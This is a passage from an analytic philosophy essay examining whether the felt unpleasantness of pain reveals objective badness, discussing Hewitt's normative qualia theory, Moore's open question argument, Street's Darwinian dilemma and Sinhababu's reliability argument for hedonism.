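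Carlsmith suspects that people are really persuaded by another line of thought, which uses an example from the philosopher Neil Sinhababu. When someone attends to her experience of yellow, she judges that it is bright, and she can hardly be wrong because she is acquainted with the yellow. When she attends to pleasure, she judges that it is good, and this judgment can seem equally secure because she is acquainted with the pleasure too. But brightness is part of how the yellow looks, so acquaintance with the yellow includes it, while on the non-naturalist's own account goodness is not part of how pleasure feels. Someone who loves yellow might look at it and judge, immediately and confidently, that it is the best of all colours. She would be acquainted with the yellow, but nobody would call her judgment secure for that reason.

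He also imagines a hedonist trying to convert a nihilist. The nihilist agrees that pleasure has a positive feel, that people experience this feel directly, and that they aren't wrong about what it is like. The hedonist concludes that people can't be wrong that pleasure is good. The nihilist replies that he agreed only that pleasure *feels* good, which describes the experience and is a different claim from saying that pleasure ought to be promoted. The cook could have the same conversation about her hand. Everyone accepts "it feels bad," but "it is bad" doesn't follow without a further premise.

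Fischer (2022) makes a related criticism of non-naturalists in general. Many of them argue from ethical phenomenology, or what moral thought and experience are like for the person who has them. Fischer thinks this argument cannot support non-naturalism by itself.

### What a realist can say back

A non-naturalist could give up on acquaintance and say that people know about value by rational intuition, a capacity for seeing that certain things are true by thinking about them. Carlsmith replies that this gives suffering no special standing. He imagines that Phoebe has formally refused to enter a machine that would give her pleasant but false experiences. Her neighbour Allan drugs her and puts her in it anyway, for the sake of the extra pleasure. Wendell sees this and is sure that Allan has wronged her. If Wendell can know by rational intuition that the pleasure of a hot bath is good, he can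 presumably know in the same way that Allan wronged Phoebe. A realist who is not a hedonist can accept this, but she then has no reason to say that suffering *itself* makes its badness known.

Alternatively, she could insist that acquaintance does extend to non-natural badness. Carlsmith thinks this is the best version for non-naturalists, but that it has serious drawbacks. If the cook says that her pain is bad because she is acquainted with its badness, then badness has effects, or at least explains something that people say. Scientists recognise no such explanation, and most philosophers think that physical events have only physical causes. Carlsmith adds that the view plausibly implies predictions about what aliens and superintelligent AI systems would believe about morality. He counts this against the view, although Pearce hopes for something very close to such a prediction.

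A better reply goes back to the nihilist's concession, where he says that "feels bad" merely describes the experience. "Feels cold" also describes an experience, but it does so by referring to coldness, since it means roughly "feels the way cold things feel." If "feels bad" works similarly, nobody could understand it without already having some idea of badness. Stern's Self-Experiential View implies something like this. The nihilist would then have to say that in every agony anyone has ever had, something struck the sufferer as bad when it was not. That position is uncomfortable but coherent, since a whole population can share an illusion, as the case of peripheral vision shows. Stern himself accepts that pleasure and pain seem good and bad, but he concludes that people have no special acquaintance with their being so.

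In *Metaethical Experientialism*, Andrew Lee rejects the step that the nihilist relies on most. He argues that facts about how experiences feel entail certain facts about value, and that anyone who knows what extreme pain is like is in a position to know that it is bad. If he is right, there are exceptions to the principle that no ethical conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises. Lee doesn't need to claim that acquaintance reveals all of a thing's properties, because on his view knowing what the pain is like is enough. Someone can also be in a position to know something without knowing it, so he can allow that newborns feel pain without knowing it is bad, and that nihilists burn their hands and still deny that the pain is bad. And because he is open to a pluralistic metaethics, in which different theories are true of different parts of ethics, he need not conclude that only pleasure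 and pain matter.

The dispute then depends on whether the nihilist is missing something. People often fail to see things they are in a position to know. A chess player may understand the rules perfectly and not notice that she can force mate in three, but she will agree once a friend takes her through the moves. If the nihilist has felt extreme pain and understands what Lee says about it, it isn't clear what Lee could show him next. He may be suppressing something obvious, as people sometimes do when they are attached to a theory. Or the entailment may seem obvious to realists only because they already regard pain as bad. Neither side has a way of deciding between these explanations that the other would accept.

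### Consciousness and value as related mysteries

Carlsmith does not think the link between consciousness and value is wholly an illusion. He warns against what he calls a "normative realism of the gaps", in which a realist locates her knowledge of value in a part of the world that nobody understands. He compares it to explaining consciousness by quantum mechanics without understanding quantum mechanics. Chalmers has joked about a law of minimisation of mystery, by which two mysterious things probably have a common source. But the gap between brain processes and feelings is different from the gap between what is and what ought to be, and closing one need not close the other.

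Dualism about consciousness is a closer parallel. Dualists think consciousness is something in addition to the physical world. When the cook says "I am conscious", physical events in her brain and throat produce the words. If consciousness has no effect on those events, she would have said the same without it, and her words are poor evidence that she is conscious. A non-naturalist faces the same problem when the cook says "pain is bad".

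Many dualists nevertheless believe that people say they are conscious *because* they are. They assume the problem has a solution, though they cannot say what it is. Carlsmith suggests that any solution might also work for value, and he calls this the mystery view. He thinks it is probably wiser to hold that consciousness and value are nothing over and above the natural world. But he treats the mystery view as his main alternative, partly because he finds it hard to believe that consciousness is nothing more than that.

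It offers non-naturalists some hope but does little for Pearce. Mathematics raises a similar puzzle, since numbers do not cause anyone's beliefs about them. If people know about consciousness, numbers and value through a single kind of insight, Wendell might learn about the wrong done to Phoebe as readily as the cook learns about her burn. The cook's suffering would then not be a privileged source of evidence.

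The parallel is also weaker than it looks. Nearly everyone except illusionists, who deny that consciousness is what it seems to be, takes it as given that they are conscious, so dualists feel entitled to assume a solution they cannot describe. The badness of pain is not a given in this argument, because the nihilist agrees that he is conscious and that his burns hurt but still asks why he should believe they are bad.

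## Normative qualia: the view that badness is a felt quality

On Hewitt's theory, the unpleasantness of a burn *is* its intrinsic badness, and the word "bad", in its most basic sense, stands for that feeling. On this view, a nihilist who agrees that his burns feel terrible, but asks why he should believe that they are also bad, has already admitted that they are bad, whether or not he realises it.

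Hewitt developed the theory in a dissertation that tries to answer a dilemma about pain posed by Street, one of her three advisers. In 2016, as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, she published *The Feeling of Value*, a book on the subject. Carlsmith calls it the most sustained defence of this kind of view that he has seen.

Hewitt had predecessors. Sidgwick defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it apprehends as desirable. Nagel, another of her advisers, argued that pain is bad whoever has it, and Rachels took a similar view of pleasure. Hewitt adds a claim about meaning. Sidgwick's definition includes both a feeling and an apprehension that it is desirable, whereas Hewitt thinks the desirability is in the feeling, and that people would have no idea of desirability if they had never felt it.

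### What a realist has to explain

Hewitt thinks that realists have mostly failed to say what they believe in, and that antirealists are right to complain about this. She sets four demands that any realist theory should meet:

1. It should give an account of the concept of goodness. This need not be a definition in other words, but it should identify what people have in mind when they call something good.
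2. It should explain how things in the world fit that concept, independently of which things people happen to call good.
3. It should explain how people can find out which things fit.
4. It should explain why people are so often wrong about what is good, and why the correct theory has not been obvious all along.

Hewitt argues that the realist theories of the time fail most of these. Her criticism of synthetic naturalism matters most here, because it explains why she makes the risky claim about meaning. Synthetic naturalists think that goodness is a natural property the way water is H2O. "Water" does not mean "H2O", and chemists had to discover that they are the same thing. They could do so because they knew to look for a clear, tasteless liquid and then examine its structure. Hewitt says that nobody has told us what to look for to find goodness. We can study which things people *call* good,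 but if their habits are arbitrary, we would learn only about those habits. She concludes that a realist has to begin with the concept of goodness.

### Badness as a feeling

The British philosopher R. M. Hare, an antirealist, asked his readers to imagine two worlds in which people care about exactly the same things. One has objective values built into it, and in the other somebody has annihilated them. Hare could see no difference between the two. Hewitt agrees that a hidden value with no connection to what people feel would be superfluous. But people are part of the world too, so value could be built into them. On Hewitt's theory, if somebody annihilated the badness in the cook's world, the cook's hand would stop feeling bad, and she would notice immediately.

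The dissertation's central claim is that "intrinsic goodness and badness just are felt qualities". Hewitt calls these qualities normative qualia because they concern how things ought to be. Like the look of red, they cannot be described to someone who has never had them, though she assumes that all her readers have. She thinks the felt badness is missing when pain stops bothering people, and that masochists feel it together with pleasure. In her view, facts about these qualities are the only basic facts about value. The stove, the cook's carelessness and her employer's indifference are bad only because they lead to unpleasant experiences or prevent pleasant ones.

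On this theory badness depends on minds, because there are no feelings without them, but it does not depend on judgments. In Hewitt's example, two people see a married couple with several children. One approves of large families and feels pleasure, and the other disapproves and feels displeasure. Their judgments explain why their feelings differ. But the second person's displeasure is bad to have whatever he or anyone else thinks about it, and nobody could have that same feeling and find it good.

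The displeasure in the example is not evidence about whether large families are bad. Many philosophers who appeal to moral experience start with indignation, shame or disapproval, which seem to be ways of noticing that something else is bad. Hewitt starts with simpler feelings and says that they need not be about anything beyond themselves. In support, she quotes the philosopher Murat Aydede on patients who received electrical stimulation in certain brain areas involved in emotion. Within five to fifteen seconds, even some seriously depressed patients felt elation or great well-being, usually about nothing in particular. If a feeling can be good without being about anything, its goodness cannot consist in correctly representing the goodness of something else.

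On Stern's view, an unpleasant experience could mislead the sufferer about its own value, whereas on Hewitt's view there is nothing for the experience to be wrong about.

Hewitt still has to explain why people think so many other things are bad in themselves, and her explanation is association. After the cook's night of sickness, the smell of oysters might turn her stomach, and she might say that oysters are revolting when the revolting thing is her own nausea. Hewitt thinks moral convictions often form in much the same way, because the brain links a feeling with things that occurred alongside it, then produces the feeling whenever one of those things comes to mind. The links are useful, since things that have hurt people are often worth avoiding. But they form too easily, sometimes after one bad experience, and they reflect the surroundings a person grew up in. This is how she meets her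 fourth demand. It also leads her to think that people resolve moral disagreements more easily by sharing each other's experiences than by arguing.

### Where the concept comes from

Hewitt meets the first three demands together. If people get the concept of badness from feeling bad, then the concept's content is that feeling, it applies to other instances of the feeling, and sufferers can tell that it applies to their own experiences because they are having them.

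The philosopher Crispin Wright doubted that there is any moral experience basic enough to give people their moral concepts. He imagined a small child who is upset to see a jockey whip his horse. The child's reaction could be moral disapproval only if he already understood that the horse was suffering, and perhaps why the jockey was whipping it. Otherwise the thundering hooves might simply have scared him. Hewitt replies that being scared is enough, because fright feels bad, and a child who has been frightened, hurt and lonely has what he needs for a basic idea of badness. As he learns to think more abstractly, he can work out that some things are bad because of what they cause, that something can be bad for one person and good for another, and eventually that something can be bad all things considered.

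Hewitt also imagines a scientist making an inventory of every quality in human experience. After listing the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist is left with two qualities that can be described only as "good" and "bad". Hewitt concludes that an accurate description of experience has to use evaluative words, and that some descriptive facts are therefore also facts about value.

The inventory proves less than she wants, because the scientist could write "pleasant" and "unpleasant", words the nihilist readily uses. Even if "good" and "bad" were the only words available, people might use them because they seek one feeling and avoid the other, much as they call a smell "fresh" without thinking it was made recently.

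Hewitt's account of how the concept of badness begins is plausible, but a concept can come to apply to more than it did at first. Children presumably learn what "hot" means partly from how hot things feel. Yet a stove is hot even when no one is there to feel it, and most adults would say that its heat is not a feeling. Perhaps "bad" likewise applies first to pain and fright and later to a betrayal that the victim never learns about. Hewitt can reply that the stove's heat causes the feeling, and that her view covers similar cases of badness because it counts whatever causes unpleasantness as instrumentally bad. But the secret betrayal may cause no unpleasantness, and people still call it bad. She has to say that they are mistaken. They may be, but the way children first learn the word does not show that they are.

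### The open question

G. E. Moore published the best-known argument against theories like Hewitt's in *Principia Ethica* in 1903. Applied to her theory, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that "intrinsically bad" simply means "unpleasant".
2. Then "This is unpleasant, but is it intrinsically bad?" means the same as "This is unpleasant, but is it unpleasant?"
3. Nobody who understood the second question could seriously wonder about the answer.
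4. People can seriously wonder about the answer to the first.
5. So "intrinsically bad" does not mean "unpleasant".

Allan Gibbard makes the same point with an example of a disagreement. Hedda thinks that only pleasure is good. Désiré thinks that "good" means "desired", and that other things besides pleasure are good. They seem to disagree. But by Désiré's definition, his claim is only that people desire other things besides pleasure, which Hedda can accept because she never denied it. Since the definition removes their disagreement, it must have left something out.

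Hewitt's theory also seems to remove her disagreement with the nihilist. She says that the cook's burn is bad, and he says that it isn't. If we replace "bad" with "unpleasant", he agrees with her.

Moore's argument is not decisive, and he later admitted that his supposed proofs were fallacious. The argument has no force against synthetic naturalism, since people could wonder whether water was H2O before they knew that it was. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, add that even a correct analysis of a concept may not be obvious to people who use the concept every day. But Hewitt has already rejected synthetic naturalism, and she accepts the argument's underlying principle that if two concepts are equivalent, it is incoherent to say that something fits one but not the other. She therefore has to show that the question about pleasure and pain only *seems* open, and she offers two main explanations.

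"Good" and "bad" have several senses. Cough medicine may taste pleasant, though it would be very bad for a child to drink the whole bottle. An ascetic who says that pleasure is always bad may mean that some other consideration always outweighs it. When people call a torturer's pleasure bad, Hewitt thinks they are responding to his disposition to enjoy other people's agony, which is about as harmful as a disposition can be. She says the pleasure itself feels like other pleasures and is to that extent good.

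The other explanation is that people judge what they associate with pleasure rather than the feeling itself. One reader associates the word "pleasure" with afternoons spent reading over coffee, and another with a preacher warning about hell. The second reader will easily believe that pleasure is bad. Hewitt thinks adding the word "intrinsically" does not solve this, because the things we associate with a feeling can seem to be part of it. She borrows John Stuart Mill's point that when something has been useful for long enough, just having it becomes a pleasure, and it is then hard to tell whether we value it for itself.

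Both explanations are reasonable for the question "Is pleasure good?", but they work much less well for the question that she and the nihilist disagree about. He looks at his burned hand and asks whether the unpleasantness is bad in itself, *even to some extent*. This wording excludes what the pain leads to, what it is a sign of and whether anything outweighs it, so the first explanation no longer applies. The second depends on what people associate with pain. Some people do associate suffering with courage or deserved punishment, but for most people pain brings to mind hospitals, accidents and fear. Those associations should make the badness of pain seem more obvious than it is, so they don't explain why somebody attending to a throbbing hand could still wonder whether the pain is bad.

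As a further test, Hewitt offers two statements that she thinks will strike most readers as incoherent once they attend to the feelings themselves: that all pleasant experiences are intrinsically and unqualifiedly bad, and that all unpleasant experiences are intrinsically and unqualifiedly good. If no definition connected pleasantness and unpleasantness with good and bad, neither statement should seem even slightly incoherent.

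But the nihilist thinks pain is neither good nor bad. It is absurd to say that grief tastes sweet, but not because grief tastes bitter. Similarly, even if it is incoherent to call pain unqualifiedly good, it may be coherent to say that it has no value of either kind. Hewitt would need the statement "This experience is unpleasant but not bad in any respect" to be incoherent. She thinks it is, but her test does not cover it.

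It is also unclear whether her two statements are incoherent or merely crazy. Philippa Foot imagined a man who insists that clasping one's hands is good, for no further reason. Gibbard says that such a man has bizarre views about how to live but is not confused about his concepts. Gibbard would presumably say the same of someone who called pain good. Hewitt replies that we would not know what this person meant. We could take him to be expressing approval of pain, but there is another concept of goodness, derived from pleasure, that cannot apply to pain.

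She is right that we would be baffled. But we would be just as baffled by a man who regularly held his hand on a hot stove, didn't enjoy it, had no further purpose, and never used the word "good". So at least some of our bafflement about the man who praises pain is about why anyone would want it, not about what his words mean.

Hewitt's definition could be correct without being obvious, so the Open Question Argument does not refute her theory. But she has not explained why the narrower question seems open, and the theory needs other support.

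### What the definition does

Carlsmith asks where that support could come from. He reduces the case for hedonism to two claims:

1. There is a special way that pleasure feels, and people are directly acquainted with it.
2. Goodness is, by definition, this way of feeling.

If people are directly acquainted with the pleasantness of pleasure, and goodness is defined as pleasantness, then people are directly acquainted with the goodness of pleasure. But under that definition, the conclusion is the same as the first premise. All the support for hedonism comes from the definition, and nobody is directly acquainted with the truth of a definition.

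He illustrates this with Wendell, who is sure both that his hot bath is good and that Allan wronged Phoebe by forcing her into the experience machine. A hedonist tells Wendell to keep the first conviction and drop the second, because he is acquainted only with the bath. When Wendell asks why that matters, the hedonist explains that goodness just is pleasantness, and when Wendell doubts this, offers to send him a chapter of Rawlette's book. Wendell had expected his own experience to settle the matter, but the hedonist's case depends on a philosophical theory. Wendell could attend to the bath for hours without learning whether he got his concept of goodness from feelings like this one, or whether that is still what the word means.

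This is a serious problem for Pearce, who says that experience itself discloses the value of pleasure and pain. It is less serious for Hewitt, who devotes a long chapter to the definition, and Carlsmith allows that she may not be resting her case on acquaintance. But she needs a reason to accept the definition, and her best one is that realism can meet all four demands if the definition is true. This may persuade someone who already believes in objective value and wants to know what it could be, but it will not persuade an antirealist, who has no reason to expect anything to meet the demands. The antirealist might even suspect that the definition appeals to realists mainly because it would give them the kind of theory they were looking for.

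Carlsmith also thinks the theory requires people to have made a strange mistake. If "bad" stands for a feeling, then someone who says that a broken promise is bad in itself seems to be saying that the promise has a feeling in it. Hewitt compares this to colour, since people may think that the green of their visual experience is in the grass. But grass does look green, whereas a broken promise doesn't seem to have a feeling in it. Hewitt can say that the thought of the broken promise is unpleasant and that people fail to notice that the unpleasantness is in the thought. This reply is a better explanation of why people condemn the broken promise than of why they would attribute to it a property that only a feeling can have.

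A nihilist can accept everything that Hewitt says exists. Carlsmith suggests that naturalists and nihilists could describe the world without evaluative words and see whether they still disagree. If they agreed on every detail of the cook's night, including the throbbing, the worry and how unpleasant it all was, it is hard to see what they could still dispute except how to use the word "bad". Carlsmith wonders whether the nihilist ever needed to deny that pleasant and unpleasant experiences exist.

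Hewitt would object that a description without evaluative words must leave out the unpleasantness, because unpleasantness is itself evaluative. This is her best reply, and it changes what she is asking the nihilist to accept.

### Is the feeling already a norm?

Readers have disagreed about whether Hewitt's theory is naturalist, and the text gives some support to both readings. Carlsmith calls it naturalist because it identifies goodness with a way of feeling, which is part of what *is* the case. Hewitt prefers the name "analytic descriptivism" and declines to say whether felt qualities are natural. She agrees with Moore that no analysis can explain goodness in non-evaluative terms, but she claims that one kind of feeling is itself evaluative. Someone who read only that claim could easily take her for a non-naturalist.

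The classification matters because Hewitt may be relying on one reading to show that the quality exists and on the other to show that it matters. If the quality is simply the way a burn feels, it clearly exists, but the nihilist can ask what makes it bad. If the quality includes the fact that the feeling ought not to occur, nothing more is needed to make it bad, but the nihilist can deny that he has ever felt such a quality. He can accept that he has felt unpleasantness, because he and Hewitt disagree about whether unpleasantness includes an "ought".

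She does commit herself to the second. When she discusses whether one person's pain concerns other people, she describes a normative quale as a single, simple quality of "ought-to-be-ness" or its opposite. But it is difficult to say what it is for a *feeling* to be an ought. Hewitt cannot give the obvious explanation, that the feeling represents something as calling for change, because she has argued that normative qualia are good or bad without representing anything. This rules out the possibility of error that comes with representation, but it also rules out the most familiar way for an experience to bear on what ought to be.

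For the same reason, Hewitt can't use a reply that helped Stern. If "feels bad" means "feels the way bad things feel", then anyone who grants that burns feel bad already has some idea of badness. But on her theory, the idea of badness comes from the feeling.

Antirealists also argue that introspection establishes less than hedonists claim. Nearly everyone agrees that pleasure is good in the sense that, other things being equal, nobody objects to it and people often want it. This describes how people respond to pleasure. Hedonists make a much stronger claim about how people should treat it. They hold that more pleasure is always better, that it would be a mistake not to value some pleasures, and that nothing else is desirable in itself. Suppose someone would rather have a short, easy life than work very hard for millions of happy years. There is no reason to think that pleasure feels any different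 to her. She disagrees with the hedonist about what to do about it, and attending to the feeling won't settle that disagreement.

Hewitt can answer part of this. She argues separately that value adds up and does not claim to know it by introspection. She thinks pain feels bad in a way that concerns anyone who could help, but she doesn't expect introspection to settle this and gives other arguments too. Her claim that pleasure is good, and pain bad, to some extent relies most on experience. This could mean that people dislike pain and, other things being equal, try to get away from it, which no antirealist disputes. Or it could mean that there is a reason to end pain whether or not anyone cares, but the feeling has not been shown to contain that much. The objection therefore applies to this modest claim as much as to the larger ones.

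### What "objective" amounts to

In the earlier example, the household considers servants' burns unimportant, but its members know that the burns hurt. According to Hewitt, if they say that the burns aren't bad in any respect, they contradict themselves or mean something different by "bad". They can't make the claim true by agreeing on it, and in this sense the badness of the burns is objective.

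The view's claim that the cook's burn is objectively bad has two parts, and neither is controversial on its own. First, the burn is unpleasant, which is a fact about the cook that the household cannot change by voting. Second, unpleasantness is bad by definition, just as bachelors are unmarried by definition. An antirealist can accept the first part, and can accept the second as a proposal about how to use the word "bad".

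Suppose that the household takes Hewitt's advice about the word. "Very well," the master says, "her burns are bad, in your sense. We don't care about them." He has not contradicted himself or made a mistake about how burns feel. Hewitt wants to say that he is still missing something, because she thinks the concept of badness includes *justifying* aversion, not merely causing it. But this brings back the earlier difficulty. If being bad includes justifying aversion, the master can ask why he should think that unpleasantness is bad, and if it doesn't, he can admit that unpleasantness is bad and ignore it. Carlsmith makes a similar point about naturalism in general: even if some part of the natural world deserves the name "normative", it isn't clear why it would have any authority over our decisions.

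The philosopher Simon Blackburn argued that morality cannot consist in perceiving qualities, because a culture could perceive the qualities and pay no attention to them. Hewitt thinks that pleasantness and unpleasantness are exceptions among natural properties, because people who feel them and have no other motives want pleasantness to continue and unpleasantness to stop.

She has since supported this with the work of Paul Brand, who spent years developing artificial warning systems for people with leprosy, which destroys feeling in the hands and feet. He gave patients gloves and socks with pressure sensors that signalled when they were harming themselves, but the signals did not move them enough to make them stop. When a later version caused real pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, the patients preferred to switch it off.

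Brand's experience suggests that unpleasantness moves people in a way that information does not. His patients wanted to be rid of the pain, and they were willing to go on injuring their hands to stop it. An antirealist would expect this too. The master, who is not in pain, has no such motive.

A defender of this view can still claim that suffering probably has a felt quality that an account of behaviour leaves out, that no opinion can alter that quality, and that ideas of good and bad may well begin with it. She can also ask the nihilist where he got his idea of badness, if not from suffering, since he must have some such idea to deny that anything is bad. He might answer that he got it from being told off as a child, from wanting things and not getting them, or from other people who believed in badness, as someone can have the idea of a witch without ever meeting one. But those answers need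 filling out, and they don't obviously explain why, of all the things people call bad, agony is the one whose badness hardly anybody can bring themselves to doubt.

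## Whether the conviction that pain is bad can be explained away

Evolution could explain why hardly anybody can doubt that agony is bad. Human ancestors who hated burns protected their hands and lived to raise children, and they would have done so whether or not anything was objectively bad. If that is the whole explanation, a cook who burned her hand would be just as convinced that her pain was bad even if nothing had objective value, so her conviction is no evidence that it is bad.

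This is a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unjustified because its causes have no connection with its truth. It does not show that the belief is false. Suppose the cook believes that the ferry leaves at nine, then remembers that she only dreamed it. The ferry may well leave at nine, but she should check the timetable. It is hard to say how we could independently check beliefs about value.

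### The Darwinian dilemma

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives the best-known argument of this kind. Her premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Across cultures, people tend to think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Natural selection would have worked against creatures with the opposite values, because they would have endangered themselves and attacked their young.

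The influence is indirect. Street doubts that anyone inherits a judgment such as "one ought to help those who help you". She thinks human ancestors inherited unreflective pulls in that direction, of a kind that chimpanzees seem to feel too, and that considered judgments grew out of them. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, human morality would presumably look very different. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative. Her dilemma runs as follows:

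1. Natural selection has strongly shaped what people value.
2. Either its influence has some relation to the objective truth about value, or it has none.
3. If it has none, most beliefs about value are probably false, because only a lucky coincidence could have made them true.
4. If it has one, the relation must be that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth about value.
5. But a better scientific explanation of what people value makes no mention of such truths.
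6. So the realist must accept either widespread error or bad science.

Street compares the third step to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist might object that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street replies that people can only test some of their values against others, so if selection has distorted all of them, reflection has no undistorted values to rely on.

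The rival explanation in the fifth step is that valuing things led our ancestors to respond usefully to their circumstances, much as a reflex makes a hand withdraw from a hot surface. Someone who feels that a favour calls for a favour in return will do better than someone who doesn't, whether or not the feeling is correct. Street thinks this explanation is simpler and clearer than the fourth step's, and that it better explains why people have the particular values they do. Some realists still defend the fourth step. Skarsaune, who replies to her separate dilemma about pain, thinks she is probably right to reject it, but Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it all fail.

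### What selection explains about a burn

Pain looks like the realist's best chance of escaping the dilemma, because people don't need a mysterious faculty to notice their own pain. But selection might explain three different things about the cook: that burns are unpleasant to her, that the unpleasantness makes her pull her hand away, and that she believes the unpleasantness is bad.

The first two points don't threaten the hedonic value realist, but the third, about the cook's belief, does. An evolutionary explanation of the cook's pain doesn't make the pain less real. Street imagines a creature that enjoyed the sensation of its bones breaking, and points out that it would leave few descendants. The realist can agree, since she doesn't claim that the sensation itself is bad.

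The utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolution undermines the idea that people may favour themselves and their families, but not the principle that everyone's good matters equally. Critics have replied that if evolution discredits partiality, it must also discredit the belief that suffering is bad, which utilitarians can hardly do without.

One defence is that the belief that pain is bad gave no evolutionary advantage, since feeling pain and disliking it were enough to make the cook take her hand off the stove. But evolution can explain a belief that was never useful. If Street is right that judgments grow out of unreflective inclinations, a creature that hates pain will probably call it bad once it can talk, whether or not it is.

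*Out Of Their Depth?* raises a further difficulty for de Lazari-Radek and Singer. If judging that pain is bad is separate from disliking it, they can resist the evolutionary explanation, but they can no longer infer that pain is bad from the fact that it feels bad. If disliking pain amounts to judging that it is bad, or implies that judgment, they can make the inference, but whatever explains the dislike also explains the judgment. This is a difficulty for Pearce too, because he needs the feeling itself to show the cook that her pain is bad.

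*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain* (Bramble 2017) responds to the same pair, and the hatred in its title suggests another line of defence. Selection could have attached pain to sugar and pleasure to burns, although the animals would have died. It is much less clear that selection could have produced an animal that felt the full unpleasantness of a burn and was not against it at all. If it could not, then hatred comes with pain, and selection never picked it from a range of alternatives, as the comparison with a drifting boat implies it did. This may well be right about hatred, but an antirealist can welcome it, as she can welcome Gularte's claim that everyone is against their own suffering.

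Hewitt's theory gives the realist a stronger reply. A debunking argument works only if the causes of a belief are unconnected with its truth. If badness is the felt quality itself, then the cook's belief that her pain is bad is caused by what makes it true, so the argument fails.

Street argues that realists who identify value with something natural must explain how people came to know that the identity holds. Our ancestors benefited from noticing when they were hurt, but being right about what badness is did not help them leave more children. Hewitt would say that the identity is a matter of what "bad" means, which people learn along with the word, so nobody needed to evolve a way of detecting it. Hewitt's reply depends on her definition of "bad", which a nihilist rejects for reasons unrelated to evolution.

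### A harmony between pain and belief

Skarsaune tries to show that the dilemma gives realists no new reason to worry. He asks what follows if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for the person who feels them, and what follows if they are not.

Suppose that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Selection got people to value nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and their standing in the group largely by making these things pleasant, which also made them good in that respect. So selection pushed people's beliefs towards the truth without any ancestor having to detect a truth about value. Skarsaune calls this a "pre-established harmony". If instead pleasure is not good and pain is not bad, people are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic than without one. Many beliefs about value would then be false,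 and it is no objection to realism that it implies this.

He admits that selection may have distorted other values, such as the urge to repay harm with harm, but he thinks these are easier to give up. Christian ethics rejects that urge, for example, whereas almost nobody can help thinking that starving is bad. He also admits that how much of human valuing depends on pleasure and pain is partly an empirical question.

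This works as a defence, because realists can consistently accept evolution. But he gives no reason to think that pain *is* bad. A nihilist can accept everything he says and hold that the second supposition is true.

### Replies that appeal to obviousness or intelligence

Stowell (2025), in blog notes on evolutionary debunking, thinks it would be silly to doubt a self-evident truth like the badness of pain just because believing it helps us survive. But the debunker aims to explain why it *seems* self-evident, so Stowell can't answer by pointing out that it does. Stowell also suggests that a belief that helps us survive may have independent support, which is a more promising reply.

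The opening post of *Debate: Morality is Objective*, a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that evolution made people intelligent enough to work out moral truths, as they worked out that there are infinitely many primes. As evidence, it cites moral beliefs with no obvious survival value, such as the belief that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

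Street considers a similar idea. She grants that our ability to do astrophysics is a by-product of other abilities. But she thinks that grasping truths about value would take a specialised capacity, and that it would be an extraordinary fluke for one to arise as a by-product of something unrelated. A realist might answer that general reasoning is enough. Even so, the existence of useless moral beliefs doesn't help defend the belief that pain is bad. That belief is about as useful as any an animal could have, so useless moral beliefs support it less than they support any other moral belief.

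A commenter in the same discussion makes the better point that someone who dismisses every deeply embedded intuition must also dismiss the intuition that emeralds will stay green, and will end up knowing nothing about the future. This is a fair warning to debunkers who distrust intuition in general. But biologists can explain why it helped our ancestors to hate burns without mentioning that pain is bad, whereas to explain why it helped our ancestors to expect the future to be like the past, they have to mention that it was.

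### Sinhababu's reliability argument

Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, accepts that evolution discredits most moral beliefs and argues that it leaves one standing. He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing, and runs the same argument for the badness of displeasure. He has three premises:

- **R1.** How reliable a way of forming beliefs is depends on how likely the beliefs it produces are to be true.
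- **R2.** Phenomenal introspection, which means attending to an experience to find out what it is like, is reliable when it leads people to believe that pleasure is good.
- **R3.** No other source of moral belief is reliable without relying on moral beliefs that are already true.

R1 defines reliability in a way that lets us express it as a number. If a process produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 are true, we should be 95.4 per cent confident in any one of them we know nothing else about. Sinhababu adds that we can't measure reliability by assuming which moral beliefs are true, since that would be circular. This leaves three tests: whether the process gets nonmoral matters right, whether it produces contradictory moral beliefs, and whether, given its history, it could be reliable only by an unlikely coincidence.

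He defends R2 by the first test. The cook can tell that a sound has volume by attending to it, and when she attends to a pleasure, she comes to believe that it is good. He infers that introspection is reliable about goodness because it is reliable about volume and much else. He compares this to Galileo's reasoning about his telescope, which Galileo had reason to trust about Jupiter because it worked on distant things on Earth.

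The other two tests support R3. Cultures have disagreed about whether genocide is permissible, so whatever produced their opinions must have produced many false ones. Evolution gives further reason for doubt. Selection favors traits that help people survive, including accurate beliefs about where food is, but Sinhababu sees no comparable reason for it to favor accurate moral beliefs. He thinks neither point counts against introspection, which accounts for only a small share of moral beliefs and has passed a test of its own.

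R3 doesn't help Sinhababu much without R2, because an antirealist can accept R1 and R3 and conclude that moral belief has no reliable source. R2 in turn depends on what we can learn by introspection. Everyone agrees that the cook can tell that her bath is pleasant and her burn unpleasant, and Schwitzgebel's doubts about introspection hardly apply to something so obvious. If "pleasure is good" means only that pleasure feels good, R2 is true, but the belief is not yet a moral one. If it means that pleasure is worth promoting, the belief seems to go beyond what the bath is like. Sinhababu himself says that introspection produces no beliefs about anything beyond experience, and he uses that limit to explain why it cannot reveal which actions are right.

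The 95.4 per cent figure doesn't help, because it applies only when we know nothing else about the belief. We know that the cook's other beliefs are about loudness, brightness and throbbing, and an antirealist says that this one is of a different kind. It may even come from a different process, since she might introspect the pleasure and then approve of it so quickly that the two seem like one step. A telescope can show Jupiter's moons because they reflect light, but the dispute here is about whether attending to a feeling can show goodness at all.

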